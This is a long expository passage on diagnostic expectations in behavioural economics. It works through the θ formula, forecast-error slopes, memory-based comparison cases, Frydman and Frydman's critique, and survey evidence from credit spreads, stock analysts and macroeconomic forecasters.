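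The diagnostic forecast depends on whether the forecaster predicts the level of the series or its change. Suppose someone asks her in period 1 how much the series will change by period 2. The rational answer is a fall of 0.2. Before the shock, the rational answer was no change, so the news about the change is −0.2, and her diagnostic forecast is a fall of 0.3. Starting from 1, that implies a value of 0.7, but when the question was about the level she answered 1.2. Both answers are consistent with the model, because Bordalo and colleagues define representativeness for one specific variable at a time. The same θ can therefore produce optimism or pessimism, and the formula doesn't specify whether people think in levels or in changes.

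### The slope that θ implies

The error-on-revision slope follows from the same equations. Call this period's news about some future date n, and last period's news about the same date k. Then

error = the effect of later shocks − θn

revision = (1 + θ)n − θk

Later shocks are unrelated to anything known now, and n is unrelated to k. The only thing connecting the error with the revision is n, which gives a covariance of −θ(1 + θ) times the variance of n. The variance of the revision is (1 + θ)² times the variance of n, plus θ² times the variance of k. Last period's shock has one more period in which to fade before the target date, so the variance of k is b² times that of n. Dividing the covariance by the variance of the revision gives

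slope = −θ(1 + θ) / [(1 + θ)² + θ²b²]

With θ = 0.5 and b = 0.8, the slope is −0.75/2.41, or about −0.31. It would be −0.33 if the forecaster started each time from a rational forecast. The slopes differ because part of each revision undoes last period's exaggeration, and that part doesn't predict the next error.

The slope has a lower limit, however large θ is. For b = 0.8, it is −0.43 at θ = 1 and −0.52 at θ = 2, and it never falls below −0.61. If a survey produced a slope of −0.8 for such a series, something else would have to be contributing, perhaps noise in the reported forecasts, which can make even a rational forecaster's slope negative.

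Persistence, b, has little effect on the slope when θ is moderate. At θ = 0.5, raising b from nearly 0 to 1 changes the slope only from −0.33 to −0.30. Bordalo and colleagues correctly emphasise that more persistent series should have slopes closer to zero, but a large gap between the slopes of two series would require different values of θ or a more complicated process than this one.

They proved the formula for forecasters who see the series only through a noisy signal, and the amount of noise drops out of the result. It does assume that:

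- the series is first-order autoregressive, with b above zero and normally distributed shocks;
- the forecaster knows how the series behaves, and has followed it long enough for her uncertainty to settle at a constant level;
- the comparison case is always one period old.

The formula applies to individual forecasters and can fail badly for their average forecast. Each forecaster lacks the others' information, so if the signals are noisy enough relative to θ, the average forecast can have a *positive* slope even when every forecaster is overreacting.

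### Forecasts of yes-or-no events

Many forecasts are probabilities that something will happen. Let q be the rational probability before the news and p the rational probability after it. The weighting rule gives "yes" a weight of p × (p/q)^θ and "no" a weight of (1 − p) × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))^θ. Dividing the one by the other gives the believed odds, and taking logarithms gives

believed log odds = rational log odds + θ × the change in rational log odds

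This has the same form as the formula for quantities, with log odds in place of the forecast. It is also the rule from the end of the previous section, because the change in log odds is the log of the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the news should raise someone's estimate of an event's probability from 10% to 20%. The odds go from 1/9 to 1/4, which is 2.25 times as high. With θ = 0.5, she multiplies the new odds by the square root of 2.25, or 1.5. That gives odds of 0.375 and a probability of about 27%. If no more news arrives, her estimate returns to 20% in the next period.

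We can also work backwards from a forecast to θ. The forecaster who raised her estimate of the chance of recession from 20% to 60% after a poor employment report should have raised it only to 43%. Her odds after the report were twice as high as they should have been, and the report's likelihood ratio was 3. Since 3^0.63 is about 2, her reaction corresponds to a θ of 0.63. An experimenter who knew the likelihood ratio would calculate θ this way, though a single forecast can't show that her θ is stable.

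The distortion in percentage points depends heavily on the rational probability. Bianchi and colleagues work through a case in which the starting probability is 40%. With θ = 0.5, the rule turns a rational 60% into 69%, 75% into 86%, 90% into 97%, and 99% into 99.9%. The excess rises from 9 points to 11, then falls to 7 and finally to less than 1. It is largest when the news is substantial but leaves doubt, and it approaches zero as the outcome becomes certain.

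Diagnostic probabilities, unlike diagnostic forecasts of quantities, need not equal the rational ones on average. In the recession example, a better report should lower the forecast to 11%, but with θ = 0.63 the forecast falls to 7%. Weighting the two diagnostic forecasts, 60% and 7%, by the chances of the two reports gives an average of about 22%, compared with a rational average of 20%. So, averaged over the possible reports, people can slightly overestimate the chance of an unlikely event.

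The parameter θ can also be negative, in which case people underreact. *The social value of overreaction to information* (2024) treats values above −1 as the meaningful range. At −1, a person would ignore the news and keep her earlier belief. As θ grows without limit, the prior no longer matters and even weak evidence produces near-certainty.

The yes-or-no version is easy to use, but laboratory evidence for it is poor. A fixed θ exaggerates all evidence in the same proportion on the log-odds scale, whereas Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Ba, Bohren and Imas found in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (2024) that people generally underreact when there are only two possibilities with even starting odds, but that most participants overreacted when there were three or more. So the 27% in the example illustrates the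 model and shouldn't be taken as a prediction of what an experimental subject would say.

### The neglected tail

A small error in estimating the average outcome can cause a large error in estimating the probability of extreme ones. Bordalo and colleagues give the example of an investor who, after good news, overestimates the average outcome by one standard deviation. The true chance of an outcome more than two standard deviations below the true average is 2.275%. Because such an outcome is more than three standard deviations below the average she expects, she puts its chance at 0.135%, about one seventeenth of the true figure.

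Meanwhile she overestimates the chance of a very good outcome. The true probability of ending up more than two standard deviations above average is also 2.275%, but she puts it at about 16%. In an earlier model by Gennaioli, Shleifer and Robert Vishny, investors neglect unlikely events in general, whereas here they neglect only the events that the news has made less likely. After bad news, people underestimate the chance of a very good outcome and overestimate the chance of a disaster.

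Lenders care particularly about the lower tail, because they lose money when a borrower fails but gain nothing extra when a borrower does very well. A lender who is only mildly optimistic about the economy could still charge far too little for the risk of default.

The example requires a large shock. With b = 0.8 and θ = 0.5, a shock of one standard deviation moves the believed average by only 0.4 standard deviations. Moving it by a whole standard deviation takes a shock of 2.5 standard deviations, and a positive shock at least that large occurs about once in 160 periods. A positive shock of one standard deviation would lower the perceived chance of the bad outcome from 2.275% to about 0.8% and raise the perceived chance of the very good one to about 5.5%. This neglect is much less extreme than in the example, but the investor still underestimates the risk of the bad outcome by nearly two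 thirds.

Bordalo and colleagues add that neglect is worse in calm times. Suppose good news makes a forecaster's estimate too high by 0.4 percentage points. If the standard deviation is one point, she puts the chance of the bad outcome at 0.8%, as before. If it is only 0.4 points, the same error is a full standard deviation, and the perceived chance falls to 0.135%. This comparison assumes the news is the same size in both cases. If shocks are proportionally smaller in calm times, the typical error is no larger relative to the standard deviation.

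### When there is nothing to exaggerate

If b = 0, this period's shock carries no information about the next period. It leaves the rational forecast at zero and doesn't change the probability of any future outcome, so all the ratios in the weighting rule equal one. Diagnostic expectations are then rational for any value of θ.

In simpler models of extrapolation, the forecasting rule doesn't adjust to the persistence of the series, b. Someone who had learned the rule "after a shock of 1, forecast 1.2" would make the same forecasts as the diagnostic forecaster in the table when b = 0.8. If she applied the rule to a series with b = 0, she would still forecast 1.2, while the diagnostic forecaster would correctly forecast 0. Experimenters can test for this difference by varying the persistence of a series and observing whether people's forecasts change with it.

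The distortion should also vanish when news settles a question completely, since no other outcome is left to come to mind. It does in the yes-or-no version, but in the formula for quantities it vanishes only when the variance is exactly zero, and then all at once. Suppose a forecaster learns that next period's value will be 0.8, give or take 0.001. The variance is tiny but not zero, so with θ = 0.5 the formula still gives a forecast of 1.2, which she knows is practically impossible. Bianchi and colleagues developed their version partly to remove this jump. In it, the exaggeration shrinks gradually as the news leaves less uncertainty.

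### The Lucas critique

Before the 1970s, economists often assumed *adaptive expectations*, in which people forecast a variable such as inflation from a fixed-weight average of its past changes. The economist Robert Lucas objected in 1976 that such models can't be used to evaluate policy, because a policy change should also change how people forecast. Bordalo and colleagues explain that if a central bank credibly promises to end high inflation, people should expect less inflation as soon as they hear the promise. Under adaptive expectations, they would lower their forecasts only after price increases slowed.

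Diagnostic expectations respond to news at once because the formula starts from the rational forecast. Suppose a promise to reduce inflation lowers the rational forecast from 5% to 3%. The news is −2 points, so with θ = 0.5 the diagnostic forecast drops to 2%. People overreact to the announcement before any prices have changed, and their forecast then returns to 3%.

Diagnostic expectations also adjust when policy changes the behaviour of the series. If the bank starts to correct deviations quickly, so that b falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the rational response to a shock of 1 falls by the same amount, and the diagnostic response falls from 1.2 to 0.3. Someone using the old rule of thumb would still forecast 1.2. This is why Bordalo and colleagues call their model forward-looking and say that it is not subject to the Lucas critique. They note that John Muth, who introduced rational expectations in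 1961, had already proposed a formula of the same form to allow for systematic errors, and they add a psychological reason for it.

The argument assumes that θ doesn't change with policy. Bordalo and colleagues hold it fixed, but acknowledge that recall may depend on effort, so θ could vary between situations. If people think harder about inflation when a central bank changes policy, a θ estimated beforehand could mislead in much the same way as the old fixed weights. The argument also assumes that people understand the new policy. Bordalo and colleagues say that someone with a mistaken picture of the economy would exaggerate changes in that picture instead. Her forecasts would then respond to a new policy only as far as her picture did.

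Frydman and Frydman (2022), in *Why Diagnostic Expectations Cannot Replace REH* (the rational expectations hypothesis), object to the model's choice of comparison case. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that no general definition of representativeness was available, and left the reference class to depend on how people interpret the situation. An experimenter can steer that interpretation by describing Linda's student activism, but an economist can't control how investors interpret news. Frydman and Frydman argue that Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer get general overreaction only by assuming that everyone's comparison case is an earlier rational forecast from the economist's own model. They build an alternative in which investors use a mistaken model of the economy, and these investors overreact in some periods and underreact in others.

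The algebra supports the objection that overreaction depends on what forecasters compare the present with. In the example, the shock should raise the forecast for the next period from 0 to 0.8. If the forecaster had been comparing the present with a world in which the forecast was 1, the formula would give 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 1), or 0.7, and she would underreact. The original assumption could still be right, and its predictions can be tested against surveys, including a negative slope for every individual forecaster of a persistent series. The objection is more damaging to the claim that the model applies everywhere, because its overreaction and its answer to the Lucas critique both depend on people comparing the present with a correct forecast from the recent past.

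## What the news is compared with

An economist needs a value for θ and a comparison case to turn news into a diagnostic forecast. The comparison case determines how long an exaggeration lasts, and sometimes whether the forecaster is too optimistic or too pessimistic. Economists have chosen it in several ways.

### Three comparison cases in one example

Take again a series that keeps 80% of its value from one period to the next. It stands at its average of 0 until a shock of 1 arrives in period 1, and no more shocks follow. A forecaster with θ = 0.5 predicts the value in period 4, and does so three times, in periods 1, 2 and 3. The rational forecast is 0.51 each time. Her own forecast depends on what she compares the present with:

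- *Last period's expectation.* This is the original no-news comparison that Bordalo and colleagues chose.
- *Last period's state.* She compares today's outlook with the whole belief that a rational forecaster held one period ago, including the greater uncertainty of that time.
- *A slow-moving memory.* She compares today's outlook with an older forecast, or with an average of several.

| Comparison case | Forecast in period 1 | Forecast in period 2 | Forecast in period 3 |
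|---|---|---|---|
| None (rational) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Last period's expectation | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Last period's state | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| The forecast from two periods ago | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| The average of the last three forecasts | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Comparing the news with last period's state makes the exaggeration smaller. The future was more uncertain then, so high outcomes already seemed less far-fetched, and the news does less to make them stand out. The difference is slight for period 4 but large for period 2. Her forecast in period 1 for period 2 is 1.00 instead of 1.20, while the rational forecast is 0.80. She is also overconfident, because the range of outcomes she expects for period 2 is about 9% too narrow.

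A longer memory makes the exaggeration last longer. If she looks back two periods, her belief stays at 0.77 for an extra period and then drops all at once. Her optimism fades gradually if she averages over three periods instead.

If she looks further back, several pieces of news can also add up. If a second shock of 1 arrives in period 2, her forecast is 0.32 too high when she looks back one period and 0.58 too high when she looks back two. If the second shock is −0.5 instead, the rational forecast falls to 0.19. If she looks back one period, she overreacts to the bad news and forecasts 0.03. If she looks back two, she still sees an improvement and forecasts 0.29. So with the same θ, she can be too pessimistic or too optimistic after a disappointment, depending on how far back she looks.

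The length of a "period" matters for the same reason. Last period's expectation is three months old in a quarterly model and a year old in an annual one, so an economist who chooses the data frequency also chooses the comparison case, perhaps without meaning to.

### A longer memory in a model of the business cycle

People's own decisions affect much of what they forecast, such as how much they'll be able to spend next year. *Diagnostic Business Cycles* (Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo, 2023) shows that, for this reason, a longer memory has much larger effects.

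Their simplest case is a person with two periods left to live who receives a windfall of 1. The interest rate is zero and her other income is unpredictable. A rational person would spend half now and save half. With θ = 0.5, she saves only 0.4. Saving makes higher spending next period more likely, and she exaggerates the change, so she expects to have 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 extra to spend. Since she is spending 0.6 now, she thinks she has divided the windfall evenly. The windfall doesn't persist, so a forecast of income alone would contain nothing to exaggerate, but her savings carry part of the windfall into the next period.

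If a consumer looks back only one period, her mistake doesn't set off any others, because she knows what she saved last period and isn't surprised by her savings now. If she looks back further, she can be. Suppose a household with no fixed end date looks back two periods and receives a windfall in period 1. In period 2 it is still richer than in its comparison case, so it keeps spending too freely. In period 3 the comparison case dates from period 1, when it had more savings than it has now. The household is disappointed and spends less than a rational household with the same savings would. As it rebuilds its savings, they may start to exceed the comparison case, and it becomes optimistic again. A single shock can set off repeated booms and busts, which are longer and larger the further back people look.

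Looking back more than one period makes forecasts inconsistent over time. The forecaster in the table expects her next forecast to equal her present one if she looks back one period, but not if she looks back two. In the second case, she forecasts 0.77 in period 1, but the formula gives 1.15 as her prediction of her own forecast in period 2. People who forecast this way make plans that they later abandon. Bianchi and colleagues address this by assuming that people believe they will be rational from the next period onwards, and are wrong about this every time. That seems reasonable for a bias that works through a mental shortcut, but it is a further assumption.

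They then put diagnostic expectations into a New Keynesian model, in which prices adjust slowly and which policymakers use widely. They fitted it to the American economy's response to unexpected interest-rate cuts between 1969 and 2006. After such a cut, consumption and hours worked rose for about ten quarters, then fell below normal and reached a low five to six years after the cut. Unlike the rational version, the diagnostic model reproduced this pattern. It also came closer to professional forecasts of inflation and growth, which they hadn't used in the fitting. Its typical error was 0.25, compared with 0.29 for the rational version.

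They estimated the comparison case from the data as a weighted average of past expectations. The weights centred on expectations from six quarters earlier, and the estimate of θ was 1.97. When they required people in the model to look back only one quarter, the estimate of θ was zero, the lowest value they allowed, which left no diagnostic expectations in the model.

The value of 1.97 isn't comparable with the 0.5 in the example, because it multiplies the news of about six quarters instead of one. The zero is a bigger problem for the original model, but other evidence supports that model. In *Incorporating Diagnostic Expectations into the New Keynesian Framework*, L’Huillier, Singh and Yoo (2022) kept the one-quarter comparison, which avoids the inconsistent plans. They fitted a similar model to post-war American data, including forecasts, allowed for many kinds of shock, and found that diagnostic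 expectations improved the fit. So whether a one-quarter comparison works seems to depend on the data and the rest of the model. Neither team observed what people were comparing the news with.

### Similarity and interference in memory

A theory of what people remember might determine the comparison case without relying on economic data. Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2023) propose one in *Memory and Probability*. They assume that people judge how likely something is by trying to recall examples of it. Experiences come to mind more easily the more similar they are to what the person is thinking about. Similar experiences that aren't examples also come to mind and make the real examples harder to recall, which psychologists call *interference*. People discard the non-examples and compare how many examples of each possibility they recalled.

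Suppose someone is judging whether young people who die are more likely to die from accidents or from sickness. When she thinks of young people dying from sickness, she also remembers the many old people who died that way. Fewer old people died in accidents, so young accident victims are easier to recall and she tends to overestimate their share. In this theory, the old are the comparison group because she remembers them, not because a modeller chose them.

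The two possibilities also interfere with each other. Thinking about young accident victims brings to mind young people who died from sickness, which pushes her estimate towards 50%. This interference, which the weighting rule with θ lacks, lets the memory model produce underreaction as well as overreaction, especially when the evidence points to something that was already likely.

Bordalo and colleagues tested both kinds of interference on 1,203 Bocconi University undergraduates. Each participant saw 20 orange and 20 blue images, one at a time, and every image was a word or a number. Participants then estimated the chance that a randomly chosen orange image was a word, with a possible bonus for accuracy, and listed the orange words they remembered. Across eight conditions, the share of words among the orange images was 50%, 55% or 70%, while the share among the blue images ranged from none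 to all.

The blue images changed participants' answers even though they were irrelevant to the question. For each share of words among the orange images, participants gave lower estimates of that share when more of the blue images were words, and they correctly recalled fewer orange words. When 55% of the orange images were words, participants overestimated the share if none of the blue images were words and underestimated it if all the blue images were.

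This is good evidence that an irrelevant comparison group can distort beliefs through memory, but it counts against the formula. In one condition, 70% of the orange images and 30% of the blue ones were words. With θ = 0.5, the formula predicts an estimate of 84% if people compare the orange images with the blue ones, and 78% if they compare them with all 40. It predicts more than 70% for any positive θ, but the average estimate was below 70%. Participants didn't overestimate the 70% even when no blue image was a word.

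In another of their experiments, 40% of the words participants saw were animals, and only the variety of the other words changed. Participants overestimated the share of animals by 1 percentage point when the other words were people's names, and by 12.7 points when they were unrelated words, which are harder to recall as a group. The true share was the same in both cases and participants had no outside group to compare with, so the weighting rule can't explain the difference.

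Judging these images is very different from forecasting inflation. In the memory model, the comparison group is everything a person remembers that lacks the feature she has been told about. For a firm whose earnings have grown rapidly, that means all the firms whose earnings haven't, which is very different from last quarter's forecast for the same firm. If anything, the theory favours a broad comparison that changes slowly, and it doesn't imply any particular lag, such as one quarter or six. In work on beliefs about the lethality of Covid, the same researchers have extended the theory to situations that people have never experienced and have to imagine using similar memories.

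### Frydman and Frydman's objection

Frydman and Frydman argue that the psychological findings don't support any general rule for choosing a comparison case, and that overreaction is an artefact of the rule Gennaioli and Shleifer chose. Their argument has four parts, which need separate answers.

Frydman and Frydman start from Kahneman and Tversky's own caution. Kahneman and Tversky left the comparison class open, and they also rejected what they called the "truth plus error" model, in which people hold a coherent set of beliefs that some bias then disturbs. The diagnostic expectations formula, a rational forecast plus θ times the news, looks very much like that model. Bordalo and colleagues can answer that the formula only summarises what the forecaster recalls. Frydman and Frydman are still right that it isn't an established psychological finding, but economists can propose it as a hypothesis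 and test it.

The memory experiments strengthen their second point, that economists can't control what investors compare the news with. In *Memory and Representativeness*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues found that different cues about the same images produced different patterns of interference. If the wording of a question can change the comparison, the wording of a news report presumably can too. Economists can still learn about the comparison, though. In their 2022 overview, Bordalo and colleagues give a version of the formula that looks back k periods, and report estimating k together with θ.

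The third claim, that the model produces overreaction by construction, is true of the original comparison case. But every model's predictions follow from its assumptions, and this assumption can fail, as the one-quarter version did in *Diagnostic Business Cycles*. Calling the model's overreaction an "artefact" would be fair only if economists presented it as evidence that people overreact.

Finally, Frydman and Frydman offer a different comparison case to show that overreaction then stops being general. They borrow from a 1998 model by Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny in which investors wrongly believe that earnings switch between two regimes. This part of the argument is weak for several reasons:

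- They count any forecast above the rational one as overreaction and any forecast below it as underreaction. Someone who becomes much too pessimistic after bad news would therefore be underreacting, which is the reverse of the usual meaning.
- Their comparison case already includes the latest observation. Their investor contrasts a correct reading of today's data with an incorrect reading of the same data, so the difference between them isn't news.
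- In the 1998 model, investors forecast with the wrong model. In Frydman and Frydman's version the wrong model is only the comparison case, so investors' forecasts move *away* from it. If the true persistence is 0.8 and the wrong model has 0.9, an investor would act as if persistence were below 0.8.
- Their formula requires the comparison case to be a bell curve, but they build it by mixing four bell curves, and such a mixture generally isn't one.

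Their conclusion doesn't depend on this construction, though, because a forecaster who compares the present with too rosy a past can underreact to good news. The best defence of the model is probably in the 2022 overview, where Bordalo and colleagues call it "surely not the final formulation" but say that researchers can estimate its parameters and compare them across data sets. That would answer most of the objection if the estimates agreed. They may roughly agree for θ, but they don't for the comparison case. Bianchi and colleagues report that earlier papers by Bordalo's group settled on four quarters for professional forecasts and eleven quarters for expected stock returns, while their own estimate was about six quarters. People may well look back further in some settings than in others, but the model would then need to explain when and why, and so far it doesn't.

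### Choosing the comparison case in advance

In the example, the exaggeration at any date equals θ times the original news times the share of the comparison that dates from before the shock. An economist who can choose the comparison's weights on past forecasts after seeing the data can therefore match any path of optimism that starts at its peak and then declines or stays level. The model can still fail, because with a positive θ a single shock can't produce an initial underreaction, or an exaggeration that grows over time in forecasts of one fixed date. Bianchi and colleagues limited the choice of weights by describing them all with two numbers, though they estimated both from the same data they wanted to explain.

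The error-on-revision slope barely changes with the lag, so researchers can learn almost nothing about the lag from it. With b = 0.8 and θ = 0.5, the slope is −0.31 if forecasters look back one period, −0.32 if they look back two, and never below −0.33 at any longer lag. Older revisions are much more informative. If a forecaster looks back one period, her previous revision, taken on its own, is unrelated to her current error. If she looks back two, it predicts her error, because she is still exaggerating the news behind that revision. One-off mistakes in reporting a forecast wouldn't create this pattern, since a mistake in an older forecast doesn't affect the current one. Researchers could use this test to estimate the lag from one set of forecasts, then hold it fixed when studying other forecasts or share prices.

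Researchers could also measure directly what forecasters compare the news with. In the experiment with animals, participants who recalled relatively more animals also gave higher estimates of their share, so recall gives some evidence of belief. A survey could ask forecasters which past episodes came to mind before asking for their forecasts. Better still, it could remind a random half of them of the outlook three months ago and the other half of the outlook two years ago. If the comparison case works as the model assumes, the two groups should react differently to the same news, and the model would predict the direction of the difference in advance.

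## Evidence from professional forecasts and rival explanations

Economists can test the model on forecasts even without knowing what forecasters compare the news with. Bordalo, Gennaioli, Shleifer and their co-authors found overreaction in forecasts of credit spreads, company earnings and the wider economy. Other theories also predict overreaction, so the most useful results are those where a rival theory predicts something different.

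### Credit spreads

A credit spread is the extra interest that a risky borrower pays compared with a safe one. In their credit-cycles paper, Bordalo and colleagues measured it as the gap between the yields on Baa-rated corporate bonds, which carry moderate risk, and ten-year US Treasury bonds. They took forecasts from Blue Chip, a monthly survey of about 40 large financial institutions, and used the average forecast in each of 64 quarters from 1999 to 2014.

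When the spread over the past year was one percentage point higher, the spread over the following year averaged 0.39 points higher, but forecasters predicted that it would be 0.65 points higher. The slope for the forecast error is therefore −0.26. Forecasters were too optimistic when spreads were narrow, as in 2005 to 2008, and too pessimistic when spreads were wide. Their revisions were also predictable, because for each additional point in the current spread, they later lowered their forecast for the same future quarter by an average of 0.36 points. Both slopes would be zero for a rational forecaster who knew how spreads behave.

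The model can account for these numbers. If we treat a year as one period, the spread's persistence b is 0.39. In the model, regressing the error on the current level of a series gives a slope of −θ × b × (1 − b²), so a slope of −0.26 implies a θ of about 0.8. The group later quoted an estimate of 0.9 for credit spreads.

A much simpler mistake would produce the same slope. A forecaster who thinks b is 0.65 when it is really 0.39 will also make errors with a slope of −0.26, even if θ is zero. The two explanations differ on whether it matters how the spread reached its current level. A diagnostic forecaster exaggerates recent news, so a spread that has just widened should distort her forecast more than one that has been wide for years. If she is simply wrong about persistence, the history makes no difference. The data cover only about two swings in the credit market, too few to tell the explanations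 apart, and Bordalo and colleagues say they don't have enough data for a stringent test even of rational expectations.

### Stock analysts and the next Google

In *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2019) sorted American companies into ten groups each December from 1981 to 2015 by how fast stock analysts expected their earnings per share to grow over the next three to five years. The average forecast was 38% a year in the top group and 4% in the bottom group. Over the following year, shares returned an average of 3% in the top group and 15% in the bottom group.

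The top group's earnings per share had grown by 56% in the three years before the sorting, while the bottom group's had fallen by 8%. Afterwards, growth slowed in the top group and earnings recovered in the bottom group. Analysts then cut their forecasts for the top group, mostly within the first year.

Using only forecasts and earnings, Bordalo and colleagues estimated that analysts reacted to news about twice as strongly as they should have (a θ of about 0.9) and that the overreaction had a time scale of about three years. The model then predicted the gap in share returns reasonably well, which is encouraging because they hadn't fitted it to returns.

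Very few companies turn into another Google, but those that do are mostly in the top group, so analysts are right to look for them there. This is the kernel of truth in their forecasts. The model predicts that analysts will overestimate how many such companies the group contains, and Bordalo and colleagues found that they do. Suppose, for example, that 1% of all companies become stars, compared with 5% of companies that have recently grown fast. If analysts compare the fast growers with all companies, a θ of 0.9 raises the share of fast growers they expect to become stars from 5% to 19%. A rule that only projects past growth forward makes no prediction about rare stars.

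As the model also predicted, the gap in returns was wider among companies with more persistent or more volatile earnings, and forecasts for the top group fell even without bad news.

The pattern is weaker for the companies that analysts were pessimistic about, and the model doesn't explain why. The gap in returns is statistically significant after adjusting for three standard risk factors, but not after also adjusting for profitability. Bordalo and colleagues dispute that such adjustments measure risk. Revisions are also hard to measure with these forecasts, because each one covers the company's next full business cycle, so two forecasts made a year apart don't cover quite the same period.

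### Twenty-two economic series

The broadest test is the 2020 study of macroeconomic forecasts by Bordalo and colleagues. They combined Blue Chip with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of about 40 forecasters that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs. This gave them 22 series of forecasts covering 18 variables, some of them going back to 1968. For each series they calculated the error-on-revision slope twice, once with individual forecasters and once with the average forecast. A few of the results show the range:

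| Forecast of | Slope for individuals | Slope for the average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government spending | −0.59 | −0.43 |
| Nominal GDP | −0.22 | 0.56 |
| Consumer prices | −0.19 | 0.29 |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | −0.19 | −0.02 |
| Three-month Treasury yield | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Unemployment | 0.34 | 0.82 |

The individual slope was negative, indicating overreaction, in 14 of the 22 series, and significantly so at the 5% level in eight. The slope for the average forecast was positive, indicating underreaction, in 17.

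Individual forecasters can overreact while their average forecast underreacts because they have different information. Suppose that growth rises by 1 point and each forecaster has only her own noisy evidence of the rise. Because of the noise, a rational forecaster would raise her forecast by only 0.4 points for each point that her evidence shows, and a diagnostic forecaster with θ = 0.5 would raise it by 0.6. If one diagnostic forecaster's evidence shows a rise of 2 points, she raises her forecast by 1.2 when only 0.8 was warranted, so she overreacts. Across many forecasters the noise cancels out, so the evidence shows an average rise of 1 point, but the average forecast rises by only 0.6. This is too little because the forecasters' combined evidence was enough to detect the whole rise, but none of them could see the others' evidence.

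In this example, the average forecast would overreact only if θ were above 1.5. It overreacts more easily when everyone sees the same news, because shared noise doesn't cancel out. Everyone sees market prices, which may be why average forecasts of long-term interest rates show little underreaction. Shared news may also help explain why even the average forecast overreacted for credit spreads and company earnings.

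Noise in the reported forecasts doesn't seem to explain the negative individual slopes, which remained when Bordalo and colleagues used the version of the test designed to remove the effect of noise. The slopes became somewhat more negative when the researchers allowed for some forecasters being permanently more optimistic than others. However, few forecasters took part for long enough to give a clear result on their own. For most variables, 20% to 30% of forecasters had a significantly negative slope, and about 5% had a significantly positive one.

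### How large is θ?

Bordalo and colleagues estimated θ from these surveys in three ways:

- They matched the overall variability of forecast errors and revisions in each series, which gave an average θ of 0.59.
- They worked backwards from each series' individual slope, using the slope formula, which gave an average of 0.42.
- They looked for the single θ that brought the model closest to the individual slopes of all 22 series at once, and found 0.5.

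These estimates agree less well than they seem to. In the second method, one series, federal government spending, strongly affects the average. Its slope, −0.59, is close to the lowest value the formula allows, where a small change in the slope implies a large change in θ. The resulting θ is 5.46, with a confidence interval from −3.4 to 27.9. Without that series, the average of the published estimates drops to about 0.15. The median of all 22 is 0.19. Using the median forecaster's slope in each series instead still gives a typical θ of only about 0.25.

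The other two methods give higher values, but they depend more on the rest of the model. The first doesn't allow a negative θ, and gives 0.30 for unemployment, where the second gives −0.28. The third compares the survey with simulated forecasts of each series' actual history, and simulated slopes can differ from the formula's. According to the formula, θ = 0.5 should produce a slope of about −0.3 in series as persistent as these, but only two of the 22 slopes are below that. So 0.5 is a reasonable value for illustrating the model, but the slopes suggest that these forecasters typically overreact to news by about 20%, not 50%.

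The model also predicts weaker overreaction in more persistent series, and the surveys show this, with a correlation of 0.49 between a series' persistence and its individual slope. But persistence has only a slight effect on the slope in the formula, far too little to explain why the actual slopes range from −0.59 to 0.34. Simulations with a single θ explain more, about a third of the variation between series. Explaining most of the rest requires a different θ for each series.

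The cause of those differences in θ is unclear. Forecasters who overreact more in one series tend to do so in others, which suggests that θ is partly a personal trait. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that forecasters may also put more effort into important figures such as GDP and inflation, and so rely less on intuition. *Diagnostic Expectations and the Macroeconomy* (2025) similarly reports that short-term overreaction and later reversals occur mainly in countries with low financial sophistication. If θ falls with effort or expertise, an estimate from professional forecasters may be too low for the general public.

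### What the model doesn't fit

Individual forecasters underreacted to news about unemployment, the federal funds rate (the overnight rate that the Federal Reserve steers) and the three-month Treasury yield. The positive individual slopes for these series contradict the basic model, which cannot produce them for any positive θ.

Bordalo and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from how the series are assumed to behave. Some economic series keep moving in the same direction for a while and then reverse. A diagnostic forecaster exaggerates both the early momentum and the later reversal, and the two exaggerations can offset each other in a test that assumes steady decay. When they allowed for momentum and reversal, Bordalo and colleagues found overreaction even for unemployment and short-term interest rates. This correction is plausible, but it left the estimates of θ as scattered as before.

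Forecasts of company earnings are also difficult for diagnostic expectations to explain. Bouchaud and co-authors found in 2019 that individual analysts mostly underreact to news when they forecast earnings 12 months ahead, although analysts overreact when they forecast growth over several years. Similarly, forecasters underreact when predicting short-term interest rates and overreact when predicting long-term rates. One possible reason, from work by Daniele D'Arienzo, is that news about the distant future leaves a lot of uncertainty, so extreme outcomes remain easy to imagine. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet explain both underreaction and overreaction by individuals with one model.

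### Five rival explanations

Each of these rivals can produce forecasts that look like overreaction, but each also makes a prediction that diagnostic expectations doesn't.

| Rival | What forecasters do | Prediction that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical extrapolation | Apply a fixed rule to past values | Forecasts react in the same way however persistent the series is |
| Natural expectations | Use too simple a model, which leaves out slow reversals | Forecasts are too high when a reversal is due (diagnostic forecasts are too low) |
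| Overconfidence in private information | Trust their own evidence too much | They underreact to public news |
| Forecasters' incentives | Report something other than what they believe | The pattern depends on rewards and reputation, so it should weaken in anonymous surveys |
| Rational learning | Update correctly but don't yet know how the series behaves | Errors shrink with experience, and nobody could have predicted them at the time |

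Mechanical extrapolation, in which forecasters apply one fixed rule to every series, fits the survey data poorly. Under such a rule, the link between revisions to forecasts for different dates would be the same in every series. Bordalo and colleagues found a closer link in more persistent series, as expected if forecasters understand how long a shock will last. Evidence from stock analysts supports the same conclusion, because the gap in returns depended on how persistent a company's earnings really were.

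Bordalo and colleagues tested Fuster, Laibson and Mendel's theory of **natural expectations** more directly. Suppose that each value of a series equals 1.2 times the previous value minus 0.4 times the one before that. News then raises the expected value for next quarter by 1, without changing the expected value for the quarter after. The rational forecast for three quarters ahead falls by 0.4. A diagnostic forecaster with θ = 0.5 lowers hers by 0.6, so the outcome tends to be 0.2 above her forecast. A forecaster with natural expectations, who overlooks the reversal, doesn't lower hers at all, so the outcome tends to be 0.4 below it. In the large majority of the series with this kind of reversal, the errors were in the direction that diagnostic expectations predicts. This is probably the clearest evidence for the model over a rival, because the two theories predict errors of opposite sign.

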